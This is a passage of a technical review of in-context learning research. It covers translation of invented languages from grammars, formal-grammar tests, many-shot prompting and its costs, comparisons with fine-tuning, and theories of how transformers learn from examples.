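| Average of all 14 phenomena | 1.8 | 9.5 | 62.9 |

Half of the 9.5% comes from the simplest phenomenon, the plural noun. The scoring is also slightly more lenient than exact match, because the team ignored word order in the Latin items and gave half credit when the only mistake was an adjective on the wrong side of its noun.

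The fall from 31% with masculine adjectives to 3% with feminine ones is the clearest evidence that complexity matters. The dictionary lists adjectives in the masculine singular, so a feminine plural needs one more change of form than a masculine plural, while the grammar excerpts are equally long in both cases. Elsewhere, items with more rules also come with longer excerpts, so it's hard to separate the difficulty of combining rules from the difficulty of finding them.

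Much of the decline could come from errors multiplying. If the model gets 66% of plural nouns and 20% of verb forms right, and the two are independent, it should get about 13% of the items that need both. It got 8%, and with 100 items the difference may be due to chance. A model can therefore score near zero on complicated sentences even if it has some ability with each of the rules involved.

Translation into English was easier because the model only had to recognise the forms, not build them. Average scores using chain of thought were 2.4% with the dictionary, 22.8% with the examples and 32.4% with the grammar. Marmonier and colleagues had expected the examples to be enough and were surprised by how much the grammar helped. It raised the score on plural nouns from 68% to 100%. When the grammar was present, chain of thought made little difference overall, but it lowered the score on past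 participle agreement from 26% to 4%.

### Training on worked reasoning

The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on several thousand items, most followed by a written-out solution like the one for *dusémépri*. All the items came from French or reversed French. Each had a new cipher key and a paraphrased grammar, so the model could not memorise the words or the text.

For translation into the invented languages, the average over the ten French phenomena rose from 13.0% to 87.7%, but the model stayed between 0 and 3% on the four Latin phenomena. The model still needed the grammar text for the higher scores. With only the dictionary and examples, it averaged 1.4% over the whole test, no better than before. For translation from the Latin-type languages into English, the average score over all the prompts fell from 10.25% to 1.33%.

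The fine-tuned model had practised the same French rules repeatedly in different spellings. It may have learned how to use one particular grammar, such as which exceptions to check before forming a plural, more than how to use grammars in general. Scores from partway through training support this reading. The team taught the phenomena in seven courses of increasing difficulty, and after five of them the model still scored 0% on past participle agreement, which is taught in the sixth. A separate copy trained only on two of the harder courses scored 92% on simple plurals and 34% on participle agreement, so what it learned carried over better to simpler material than to harder material.

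Šnajdr and colleagues saw a similar narrowing when they fine-tuned models on real languages, but what the models learned through reinforcement learning carried over to languages left out of training. Marmonier and colleagues suggest trying reinforcement learning for this reason, along with training on a wider range of languages.

They used one model, which predates reasoning models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They also gave it exactly the dictionary entries it needed, which no real user could count on. But the model has to read the cipher's letter sequences in many small pieces, which may have made the task harder than the grammar alone would. Researchers can use formal grammars to test reasoning models on stated rules, with finer control over how hard the rules are.

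### Deciding whether a string follows the rules

A formal grammar is a list of rules for generating strings of symbols. In a context-free grammar, each rule replaces one symbol with others, regardless of the surrounding symbols. Programmers use such grammars to define the syntax of programming languages, and linguists have long used them as simplified models of human languages. An experimenter can set the difficulty of a task by choosing the number of rules and the length of the string, and a program can check every answer.

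Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, gave models a randomly generated grammar and a string, and asked whether the grammar can produce that string. With the symbols renamed, one small case has these rules among others:

S → P Q  
P → R P  
P → *t23*  
R → *t30*  
R → *t24*  
Q → *t4*

The grammar can generate the string *t30 t24 t24 t23 t4*. The first rule turns S into P Q, and Q becomes the final *t4*. Using the second rule three times turns P into R R R P, which can become *t30 t24 t24 t23*. GPT-4.1 mini found this derivation by trying the possible ways of splitting the string and skipping rules that did not apply.

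The work grows quickly with length. For G rules and a string of ℓ symbols, standard methods need a number of steps proportional to

G × ℓ³

so going from 10 symbols to 50 multiplies the work by 125. The benchmark has 200 grammars with up to 500 rules of the kind that combine symbols, and strings of 1 to 50 symbols. Everything in it fits easily into a modern context window.

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, did best with 70.4%, where guessing scores 50%. GPT-4.1 mini scored 63.4%, o4-mini (another reasoning model) 59.2%, and the larger GPT-4.1 only 53.9%. Three small open models scored just below 50%. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of combining rules, and with close to 500 rules, every model scored at or below chance. Accuracy also fell as strings got longer, most steeply between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model.

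These scores are probably flattering, because the invalid strings were random sequences. Near misses would be harder to reject.

The models' written reasoning shows part of what went wrong. On short strings, the GPT-4.1 models mostly tried to derive the string from the rules. On longer ones, they increasingly argued from features that prove nothing, such as the string's length. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the answers this way and had people check a sample. The amount of reasoning should have risen steeply with string length, but around the length where the models changed approach, it peaked at about a tenth of the permitted number of tokens and then declined. OpenAI hides the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their token counts followed the same curve, which suggests that they also began to guess.

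A model that stops early may still be able to apply the rules, and it might do better with a prompt or training that keeps it from stopping. RELIC's scores are therefore best read as what these models did by default in April 2025. One attempt at training, which fine-tuned two small Gemma models on grammars, strings and correct yes-or-no answers, brought no measurable gain, but those answers contained no derivations to learn from.

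RELIC also tests a narrower ability than learning a skill from scratch. The models' training data very likely covered methods for checking strings against grammars, but it did not include these particular grammars. A correct answer therefore shows a model applying a familiar method to new rules.

### Translating between two specified languages

Rules can also come in pairs, so that one grammar generates a sentence and its translation together. For English and Japanese, a paired rule might be

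verb phrase → ⟨verb object, object verb⟩

which puts the verb before the object in English and after it in Japanese. Other rules pair the words, such as "open" with *akemasu*. Together they turn "I open the box" into *watashi wa hako wo akemasu*.

Petty and colleagues (2026) used grammars of this sort with two invented vocabularies, where a rule might pair *rutsal* with *bodnodfuwtad*. The model received a grammar and a sentence to translate, but no example translations. The grammars had between 25 and just under 10,000 rules, and the sentences had 3 to 50 words. The team tested three sizes each of GPT-5 and Gemma 3 and counted only exact matches as correct.

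GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were almost always right on the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. They had no examples to copy and had not seen the languages before, so they must have used the rules. Accuracy dropped sharply as the grammar grew. Some models handled grammars of a few hundred words but did much worse as grammars approached the several thousand words that a human language needs. Accuracy also dropped with sentence length, though less sharply. Models could manage sentences under 10 words but were noticeably less accurate on those over 20.

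The team then tested GPT-5 while varying one feature of the languages at a time. Changing the word order made no significant difference, even when the target language put the object first and the subject last, an order found in fewer than 1% of the world's languages. GPT-5 could evidently reorder a sentence according to a rule it had just read.

Verb endings caused more trouble. GPT-5 did best when neither language marked person and number on the verb, and worst when only the target language did. In that case, one source-language verb corresponds to several target-language forms. The team accepted any of those forms as correct, so choosing the wrong ending can't explain the lower score. A longer list of similar-looking words may have made the right entry harder to find.

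The most common mistakes also involved vocabulary. Models used the wrong word from the target language, made up a word, or left a word untranslated. This is almost the reverse of the Kalamang results, where models seemed to learn the words but little of the grammar. Much of the difficulty of a 5,000-rule grammar may come from having to look up words in a long list repeatedly without a mistake. That would also explain why sentence length matters, because a 30-word sentence needs about 30 correct lookups.

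GPT-5's accuracy also depended on the alphabet of the target language. It was highest for Latin letters, lower for Cyrillic, lower still for Hebrew, and very low for Hebrew with vowel marks. The vocabulary was equally new in every script, so using an invented language rules out memorisation but doesn't remove all influence of training, because a model still works better with symbols it has seen often.

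### Learning the language from its strings alone

A model that gets only strings from a formal language, and no grammar, has to learn from those examples. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared placing the strings in the model's context with fine-tuning the model on the same strings. The study tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights on six languages, built from two grammars and three sets of symbols. The models received no instructions.

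The test measured whether a model gives valid strings a higher probability than invalid ones made by changing a single symbol. The score, known as AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen valid string gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen invalid one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, for example 512. With up to 32 strings in the context, average scores ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral families. Fine-tuning generally did better than learning from context when both used the same number of strings, and the gap grew with more strings. Learning from context came close in three models of about seven billion weights. Newer or larger models were not reliably better at learning from context. Llama 2 7B beat Llama 3.1 8B, and the 7B Mistral model beat the 12B one.

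Fine-tuning lost its advantage when the test language differed from the one in the examples. Ghosh and colleagues taught a model one language and then tested it on five variants, each with one more altered rule than the last. Fine-tuning and in-context learning did about equally well, and both generalized well only to the closest variant.

Changing the symbols while keeping the grammar affected learning from context much more than it affected fine-tuning. Learning from context did worst with tokens that had barely appeared in the model's original training, which fits the effect of the alphabet on GPT-5. But these were small models without instruction training, and the result may differ for the large models that people give manuals to.

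### Why explanations help in some tests and not others

Aycock and colleagues found that grammatical explanations added little or nothing to the examples for Kalamang. In Marmonier and colleagues' test, adding the grammar text to the dictionary and examples raised the translation score in both directions. Petty and colleagues present their results as evidence against Aycock and colleagues' conclusion. Both sets of results could be correct, because the studies differ in several ways.

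The two tests handled vocabulary differently. Marmonier and colleagues put the dictionary entries for every item into every prompt, so the score depended on using the right forms. The Kalamang scores varied heavily with how many of the test words a prompt covered, which could hide a small benefit from the grammar rules.

The examples also contributed different amounts of information. Of the 240 words in Marmonier and colleagues' French dictionary, 191 appear nowhere in the grammar, and the excerpts contain only a few translated phrases. Visser's book has roughly 1,200 sentence pairs. Many patterns her prose describes must also appear in those sentences, often several times, so the prose adds less.

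Finding the right explanation may matter as much as understanding it. In *Explain-then-Process*, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two similar sentences is grammatical. For example, "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes" is grammatical, but "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes" is not, because "ever" falls outside the part of the sentence that "only" governs. On hard English pairs like this one, GPT-4o scored 75.8% when the prompt explained an irrelevant point of grammar and 90.2% when it explained the relevant one. When the prompt explained all the phenomena in the test, as a small textbook would, the score was only 77.8%, even though the relevant explanation was still included.

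GPT-4o already knew English, so the single explanation may have helped it recall a rule from training. Even so, the gap between one explanation and the whole collection resembles the difference between the two translation studies. Marmonier and colleagues supplied only the relevant excerpts, whereas Gemini had to find the relevant explanations in a whole book.

Petty and colleagues' results are less direct evidence about grammar books than they suggest. A formal grammar states every rule unambiguously in the same notation, without discussion, and reads more like a program than like Visser's prose. GPT-5's success with small grammars shows that a model can translate from stated rules without any examples, but not that it can extract those rules from 500 pages written for linguists.

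Ordinary sentences also usually require several rules at once, and GPT-4o-mini failed when it had to combine rules. A test made only of such sentences would have shown hardly any benefit from the grammar text.

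## Learning from hundreds or thousands of examples

Many tasks have no grammar book or manual, but plenty of solved examples. A bank may have thousands of customer messages that its staff have sorted by topic, and no written rules for sorting them. Many-shot prompting places hundreds or thousands of such examples in the context window. These experiments became possible only once models had longer windows than GPT-3's.

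Most of these experiments have the same design. Researchers fix a task and a model and set aside some solved examples as test questions. They put k of the remaining examples into the prompt, add one test question, and repeat this for every test question. Then they raise k, often by doubling it, and plot the score against k. The choice or order of examples can affect the score, so they usually average over several random draws.

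If a model's score jumps with the first few examples and then levels off, the examples probably just showed the model what sort of answer to give. If the score is still rising at a thousand examples, the later ones probably contain something that was missing from both the earlier examples and the model's training.

### How far the scores rise

Two papers from 2024 were the first to plot performance as the number of examples grew into the hundreds or thousands. One of them, *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal and colleagues), tested Gemini 1.5 Pro. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) summarises its result as a general improvement with more examples, on tasks well beyond sorting texts into categories. The reasoning tasks included mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions and a set of puzzles called BIG-Bench Hard.

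Agarwal and colleagues also tried examples with model-written solutions. The model attempted each problem several times, and the researchers kept the attempts that reached the known answer. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (Honda, Murakami and Zhang, 2025) reports that these examples work better than plain question-and-answer pairs over a broad range of example counts. People don't have to write out the solutions, but the method still requires known answers.

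The other paper, *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024), tested open models with about seven billion weights on five sets of short texts to sort into categories. One set, Banking-77, has 77 categories of customer message, such as "top up failed" and "lost or stolen card". Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised accuracy by as much as 50.8 points, and by 36.8 points on average for a version of Llama 2 with a window of 80,000 tokens. Some scores were still rising past 2,000 examples.

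Ten examples cannot cover 77 categories, so a large part of this gain is unsurprising. Stronger models levelled off sooner. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 examples of a similar task with about 150 categories, and both models' accuracy flattened quite early. Some of the initial rise came from the models no longer inventing categories.

### Near matches or a rule

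A model can sort a new message by finding the most similar example and copying its category. It can also use all the examples to work out what separates the categories. Both methods improve with more examples, so we can't tell which one a model is using just from how its accuracy changes as examples are added.

Bertsch and colleagues think that their models mostly found examples that closely matched the test question. In one comparison, they chose the examples for each test question by word overlap. On Banking-77, this beat choosing at random by 51.5 points with one example but only 4.9 points with 1,500. The gap would shrink like this if the models relied on close matches, because a large random set usually contains a few.

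The researchers also limited what the model could use while it read the examples. Normally, a model can draw on everything earlier in the context. Here, the examples were divided into blocks, and while reading each block the model could use only that block, the two before it and the first block in the prompt. It could still use all the blocks when it reached the test question. With blocks of 50 examples, the model kept 95% of its normal performance on Banking-77. Its performance should have dropped much further if it had to compare examples across the whole prompt to build up a rule.

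That is good evidence against a rule that needs the whole set, but the model may still learn something from a smaller group of examples. With blocks of 50, it could use up to 199 other examples when processing each one, which is enough to learn something about the categories. With blocks of fewer than ten, performance fell almost to zero, so the examples do affect how the model processes other examples.

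Zou and colleagues looked for the same distinction in a wider range of tasks. They removed the 10% of examples most similar to the test question, then separately the 10% least similar, and compared the scores:

ratio = score without the least similar examples / score without the most similar examples

They averaged this ratio over prompts of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. If a model scores 72 without the least similar examples and 60 without the most similar, the ratio is 1.2, and the model depends on near matches. Text-sorting tasks had high ratios, while the ratio was close to 1 for mathematics, summarising news and most of the puzzles. Removing similar examples might also remove every example of the right category, so the team tried replacing them with dissimilar examples from the same category, and found the same pattern.

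They call the tasks with a ratio near 1 "all-sample learning", on the view that a model has to learn from every example to do them. But the ratio would also be close to 1 if the model got nothing from any of the examples. The average scores suggest that this happened quite often:

| Model and type of task | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B, near matches suffice | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
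| Qwen2 72B, "all-sample" | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, near matches suffice | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, "all-sample" | 53.3 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
| Mistral Large, near matches suffice | 49.2 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 61.9 |
| Mistral Large, "all-sample" | 61.5 | 60.9 | 50.0 | 16.7 |

Qwen2 72B doubled its score on tasks where examples similar to the question are enough, but gained almost nothing on other tasks. Zou and colleagues found that on some "all-sample" tasks, adding new examples helped little more than repeating the old ones.

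Newer reasoning models may benefit more from many worked examples than other models do. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 examples with fully worked solutions. For models that answer without reasoning at length, such as Llama 3.3 70B, adding more worked solutions in mathematics gave unstable results and often lowered scores. Reasoning models mostly improved. Qwen3-14B's score on geometry problems rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, while it wrote 24% less reasoning per problem.

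Near matches between the examples and the test question don't explain this result well. When Chung and colleagues chose examples by similarity to the test question, accuracy improved on Banking-77. On geometry, number theory and detective stories, however, similar examples led to lower accuracy than dissimilar or unselected ones. Geometry problems that look alike can need different methods, so the solution to one may mislead the model on another. The researchers conclude that reasoning models learn procedures from the examples. That may be right, but the examples could also have helped the models recall methods they had learned in training.

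### Choosing and ordering the examples

When only a handful of examples fitted in the context window, researchers put a lot of effort into choosing them. Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, tested whether careful selection still improves results when the window is much longer. They compared random choice with four methods, which favoured similar examples, varied examples, hard examples, or a sequence from easy to hard. Across 18 datasets in translation, summarisation, reasoning and classification, tested with two Gemini 1.5 models and Llama 3.1 70B, these methods were significantly better than random choice in only 18 of 216 comparisons.

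A random set also takes less computation to use, because the model's provider can process it once and reuse the result for every question, whereas examples chosen for each question need new processing.

*Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on Banking-77 with Llama 3.1 8B. Choosing examples by similarity worked well for small sets, but random sets held up better as the number of examples grew.

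Order also matters less with more examples, at least for simple tasks. In Bertsch and colleagues' experiments, reshuffling 1,000 examples changed fewer than half as many answers as reshuffling ten. But grouping 1,169 examples by category lowered accuracy by 25.7 points compared with a random order. For problems with worked solutions, Chung and colleagues found that order mattered more as they added examples. Arranging 64 examples so that each led smoothly to the next gained up to 5.4 points on a mathematics task.

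### Compared with fine-tuning

A thousand solved cases are also enough to fine-tune a model. Bertsch and colleagues compared fine-tuning with many-shot prompting on the same examples, using Llama 2. With relatively few examples, prompting generally beat LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. On most datasets, LoRA never caught up with prompting as examples were added. Full fine-tuning usually gave the best score, but it needed far more examples than the context window could hold. On the dataset with the most categories, neither kind of fine-tuning beat prompting with the same number of examples.

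This differs from Ghosh and colleagues' result with strings from formal languages, where fine-tuning generally did better for the same number of examples. The material may explain the difference. A model that has read a lot of English already has a fair idea of what "lost or stolen card" means, so it needs only a few examples to connect messages with categories. It has no such knowledge to draw on with strings of arbitrary symbols.

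*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that three examples in the prompt did as well as fine-tuning on 5,000. With more data, fine-tuning kept improving, while prompting scores declined and then dropped sharply beyond 900 examples.

Developers can also train a model to make better use of many examples. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) describes a model given extra training of this kind to make predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy improved by over 15% as the number of examples rose from 8 to 512. GPT-5-mini improved by about 4.7% and o3-mini by 1.8%, with a decline after 64 examples. As with Šnajdr and colleagues' translation models, small gains from reference material may partly reflect a lack of training in using it.

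### Where the curves flatten or fall

Honda and colleagues repeated the reasoning tests of Agarwal and colleagues with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. They compared using 8 examples with using all available examples, between 100 and 400 depending on the task. Accuracy improved by more than one point on only eight of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, where the average rose from 87.1% to 91.0%. Because the team selected these eight tasks for showing a gain, the average probably overstates the method's benefit slightly.

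GPT-4.1 gained nothing from the additional examples on school and competition mathematics or on the science questions. A later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro also gained nothing on competition mathematics, scoring 86.3% with 8 examples and 82.3% with 400. The version that Agarwal and colleagues used was no longer available, so nobody can repeat their test exactly. Honda and colleagues suggest that strong models already know this mathematics and need only a few examples to recall it. Long prompts also led to more answers in the wrong format.

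Elsewhere the turning point varies a great deal:

- On Banking-77, Upasani and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B improved until it had 50 to 70 examples per category, or roughly 3,900 to 5,400 in all.
- With model-written solutions to science questions, Llama 3.3 70B peaked at four examples in the same study.
- *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B fell from 76% to 73% on a science quiz between 256 and 512 examples.
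- Gemini 2.0 models levelled off at about ten examples on algebra tasks and mostly declined after 50, according to *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025).
- Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five small models on judging whether one sentence follows from another. A few representative examples did as well as larger sets, or better.

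Additional sentence pairs improved translation only slightly in most of these studies, including those by Upasani and colleagues and by Zou and colleagues. Both groups used standard test collections that include widely spoken languages, which the models already translate well, so their results don't conflict with the large benefit that Gemini got from the parallel examples in the Kalamang grammar.

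Scores can fall just because the prompt is longer. Baek and colleagues repeated examples once they ran out of new ones, which lengthened the prompt without adding anything to learn. Scores generally began to fall when the prompt took up more than a quarter of the context window. Zou and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B got stuck in loops at 128,000 tokens and made arithmetic mistakes that it did not make with shorter prompts. They suspect that its developers trained it on too few long documents. They ran the largest open models in compressed form, but expect the full versions to behave similarly.

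These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle longer prompts. The flat curves in mathematics are less likely to change, because a model that already knows how to solve a problem gains little from more examples.

### New arithmetic, with and without the rule

*MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of arithmetic in nine ways to test whether a model can learn something that contradicts its training. In one version, the plus sign means multiplication, so 123 + 10 is 1,230. In another, every number has its digits reversed, including the result. The sum 123 + 10 then becomes 321 + 1, which is 322, and the answer is 223. The prompt either gives solved sums from which the model has to work out the rule, states the rule, or does both.

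These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Neither | 512 examples | Rule alone | Rule and 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8 | 87.2 | 83.7 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 18.9 | 65.2 | 83.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 47.2 | 71.4 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8 | 51.1 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0 | 38.7 | 63.5 | 72.2 |

The scores in the first column are above zero because ordinary arithmetic sometimes gives the right answer by coincidence. If the digits 1 and 2 are swapped, for example, 123 + 10 becomes 213 + 20, or 233, and swapping the digits back gives 133, the same answer as ordinary arithmetic.

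Every model in the table except GPT-5 scored higher when given a sentence stating the rule than when given 512 solved cases. Given only examples, GPT-5 reached 73.3% with eight and 83.3% with 64, and improved little with more. It was also the only one of these models that gained more than ten points from examples when it already had the rule.

With few examples, the models often reverted to ordinary arithmetic. With more examples, they did this less often and increasingly made new mistakes trying to apply the changed rule. So examples can override what a model learned in training, but extra training on ordinary mathematics may make that harder. With 64 examples, the general version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 34.7%, while a version adapted to mathematics scored 20.4%, barely better than it did with no examples.

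Honda and colleagues got a comparable result by having the model write the explanation. GPT-4.1 read all the examples for a puzzle and wrote a "cheat sheet" of advice on the difficult ones. With this sheet and two examples to show the format, it averaged 90.0% on the eight puzzles, compared with 91.0% with the full set of examples. The prompt shrank from about 42,000 tokens to 2,000, so most of what GPT-4.1 had learned from the examples could fit on a page or two.

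The sheet worked least well on a puzzle about pronouns, where the right answer is sometimes "ambiguous". It included advice to use common sense to decide whom a pronoun refers to. After the researchers deleted that advice and told the model not to use common sense, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 89.7%. A mistake like this would be much harder to find in a list of 150 examples.

### What the examples cost

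The length of an example varies with the task. In Zou and colleagues' collection, a message from Banking-77 takes about 13 tokens, and a mathematics problem with its solution takes between about 190 and 410. At 200 tokens each, 1,000 examples fill

1,000 × 200 = 200,000 tokens

or a fifth of a million-token window. The model needs all of them for every question, so a test with 100 questions involves 20 million tokens of input.

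Providers store the result of processing repeated text and charge less for it. Even with this discount, Honda and colleagues paid $1.20 for the input to 100 logic questions with 150 examples each, compared with about 6 cents with eight examples. The questions took 288 seconds with 150 examples and 158 seconds with eight. Their bill works out at 50 cents per million tokens, so the 1,000 examples would cost $10 per 100 questions, and eight examples of the same length about 8 cents.

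Fine-tuning takes more compute at the start than prompting, but much less per question. Bertsch and colleagues note that someone with many questions to answer might prefer fine-tuning on 4,096 examples to prompting with 1,000, even if the two score about the same.

### When solved cases are scarce

All of these experiments need a large number of solved examples, which don't exist for many skills. One response is to have a model write more. Baek and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 3,000 new examples for each task and kept the better half. Adding these to the real examples raised the average score on reasoning tasks from 0.650 to 0.696. With only the generated examples, the average was 0.611, lower than with only the real ones.

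Invented examples are likely to be least reliable for unfamiliar skills, where mistakes also do the most harm. When the researchers put wrong answers in some of the examples, the models performed fairly well until about a quarter were wrong. Beyond that, scores fell furthest in tasks such as translation into Bemba and Ewe, two languages with little written material, presumably because the models had less prior knowledge to use. Model-written solutions have a related weakness, because the usual way of filtering them requires already having the correct answers.

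Someone learning to use a new machine or carry out an uncommon laboratory procedure is more likely to have a manual and a few worked examples than a thousand solved ones. A many-shot curve is little help in predicting how well a model would do with just the manual and a few examples.

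## What happens inside the model

Brown and colleagues could not tell whether examples teach a model a new task or help it recognise one it already knows, and test scores alone rarely settle the question. According to the selection view of in-context learning, training has stored the task in the weights, and the context only identifies it. According to the learning view, the model works out something new from the context.

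### Identifying a task from training

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) puts the selection view into mathematical form. One of its prompts gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. Lists like this are unusual in ordinary text, but short biographies are common, and a nationality often follows a name in them. A model has to infer what kind of text it has been given to predict the next word of a biography, and the same inference works for the list.

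The theory treats the model's prediction as an average over all the tasks it met in training:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

The sum runs over tasks, and each example in the prompt changes the second factor. If every example is three times as likely in a text about nationalities as in one about occupations, ten examples multiply the odds in favour of nationalities by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The other tasks then hardly affect the answer. Xie and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, the prediction becomes as good as possible if the tasks differ enough. But the proof assumes that the right task was part of training, so it doesn't cover new tasks.

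Their experiment does test new tasks. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind GPT-3 and most later language models) on artificial documents, each generated by one of five random processes. The models continued prompts from those processes better when given more examples. When the prompts came from five processes absent from training, in-context learning failed. The selection view predicts this failure, but training on only five processes does little to encourage a more general ability. The model in this test was also tiny, with about 29 million weights, roughly one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3.

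### Random, reversed and meaningless labels

If examples only identify the task, their answers don't need to be right. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the answers in the prompt with random ones, so an enthusiastic film review might be labelled "negative". They tested six models, including GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples. For nearly all models, random answers lowered the score by no more than five points. The average loss was 2.6 points for sorting texts into categories and 1.7 for multiple-choice questions.

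Other changes usually lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences reduced most of the models' scores by 3 to 16 points. The examples apparently helped by showing what kind of text and which set of answers to expect. Min and colleagues suspected that written instructions work the same way, helping a model recover an ability it already has without teaching it a new one. If that were true in general, a model could not learn much from a manual.

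Some effects are larger than the averages. Random labels lowered the score of one model, GPT-J, by nearly 14 points on a financial news dataset. Random labels also contain no new rule to learn, so a model can do no better than rely on what it already knows. Consistently reversed labels are a better test of learning because they do contain a rule.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues reversed every label in the prompt but scored the answers against the original labels. A model that follows the examples perfectly should therefore score close to zero. Small models hardly changed their answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it mostly followed the reversed labels. The original GPT-3 fell only to about 50%, despite its 175 billion weights.

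The researchers also replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar". This hurt small models much more than large ones. Flan-PaLM, a version of Google's PaLM fine-tuned to follow instructions, did better than PaLM with these arbitrary labels but could not follow reversed ones. The extra training seems to have strengthened its existing associations as well as its ability to learn new ones. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on arbitrary labels restores the ability to follow reversed labels, even though the training includes none.

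In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) ran both kinds of test on the same models, which had between 350 million and 175 billion weights. Scores rose with model size and the number of examples when the labels were numbers, but stayed about the same when the labels were random. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and a model with 66 billion weights did as well with numbers as with the real labels. It seems that small models can recognise a familiar task, but that learning a new set of labels takes a larger model.

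Even this may not be learning in a strong sense. A model that learns to answer "1" for a favourable review can already recognise a favourable review, so only the label is new. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that large models may be connecting the examples to concepts from training, which would be an advanced form of recognition. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) supports the learning view more strongly, concluding that models can learn truly novel tasks from context. But it finds that examples can't fully overcome the associations a model brings from training, and that the examples closest to the question have more influence than the rest.

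### Fitting a function from examples

The cleanest evidence for the learning view comes from transformers that work with numbers instead of language. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) describes a test in which each prompt hides a rule of the form

f(x) = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

The prompt lists several inputs x with their values f(x), followed by a new input whose value the model has to predict. The 20 numbers in w are drawn at random for each prompt, so the model can't have stored them in training and has to work them out, at least implicitly, from the examples. According to Wei and colleagues, later work on such simple settings shows that transformers carry out standard statistical methods, including ridge regression and gradient descent.

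Gradient descent is the method that developers use to train models, by repeatedly adjusting the weights in the direction that reduces the error. A model can imitate it on a small scale without changing its own weights. Suppose that the estimate of w starts at zero, and the aim is to reduce the squared error on the examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). One step of size η changes the estimate to η Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then

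ŷ = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

One step of gradient descent can produce an answer that is a sum of the earlier answers, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one. A transformer's attention layers compute similar sums. They compare the current position with earlier positions and add up information from those positions, giving more weight to better matches. A simplified attention layer with suitable weights can therefore produce the same answer as the gradient descent step.

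Suppose the hidden w is (2, −1). The examples are (1, 0) with the value 2, and (0, 1) with the value −1. For the new input (3, 1) and a step size of 1, the formula gives 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5, which is correct. These example inputs are unusually convenient. With random inputs, a single step gives only a rough estimate, which further layers would have to improve.

This shows what a transformer can do after training on only such problems. The evidence for large language models is less direct. Pan and colleagues cite a study that found similarities between in-context learning and fine-tuning on real language tasks, but different computations can give similar results. Wei and colleagues found that large enough language models can learn from examples to separate lists of numbers into two classes, but this finding doesn't explain how the models do it.

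The same computation can also count as both selecting a task and learning a function. In the formula of Xie and colleagues, the "tasks" could be all possible values of w. If w and the measurement errors follow bell curves, averaging over every w according to how well it fits the examples gives exactly the same answer as ridge regression. Much of the disagreement between the selection and learning views is about how wide a family of tasks training has prepared the model for. That family is very narrow if the training data come from five random processes, and very wide if they come from the text of the internet. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) even describes transformers that handled types of function absent from their training.

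*How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) examines a case that may be closer to language, in which the model first converts each input into a more useful representation, then uses the examples to fit a simple function to that representation. The paper shows how to construct transformers that do this and reports several of the expected mechanisms in trained ones. In a language model, the representations could come from training, and the context could supply a new way to combine them.

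### Induction heads and task vectors

Each attention layer has several attention heads, which make their comparisons separately. An induction head is one that continues a repeated pattern. Suppose the word list for the invented language contains "gorn lamp", and the text later reaches *gorn* again. Treating each word as a single token, the mechanism works like this:

1. A head in an earlier layer adds information about the preceding token to each position. The position of "lamp" now indicates that it follows *gorn*.
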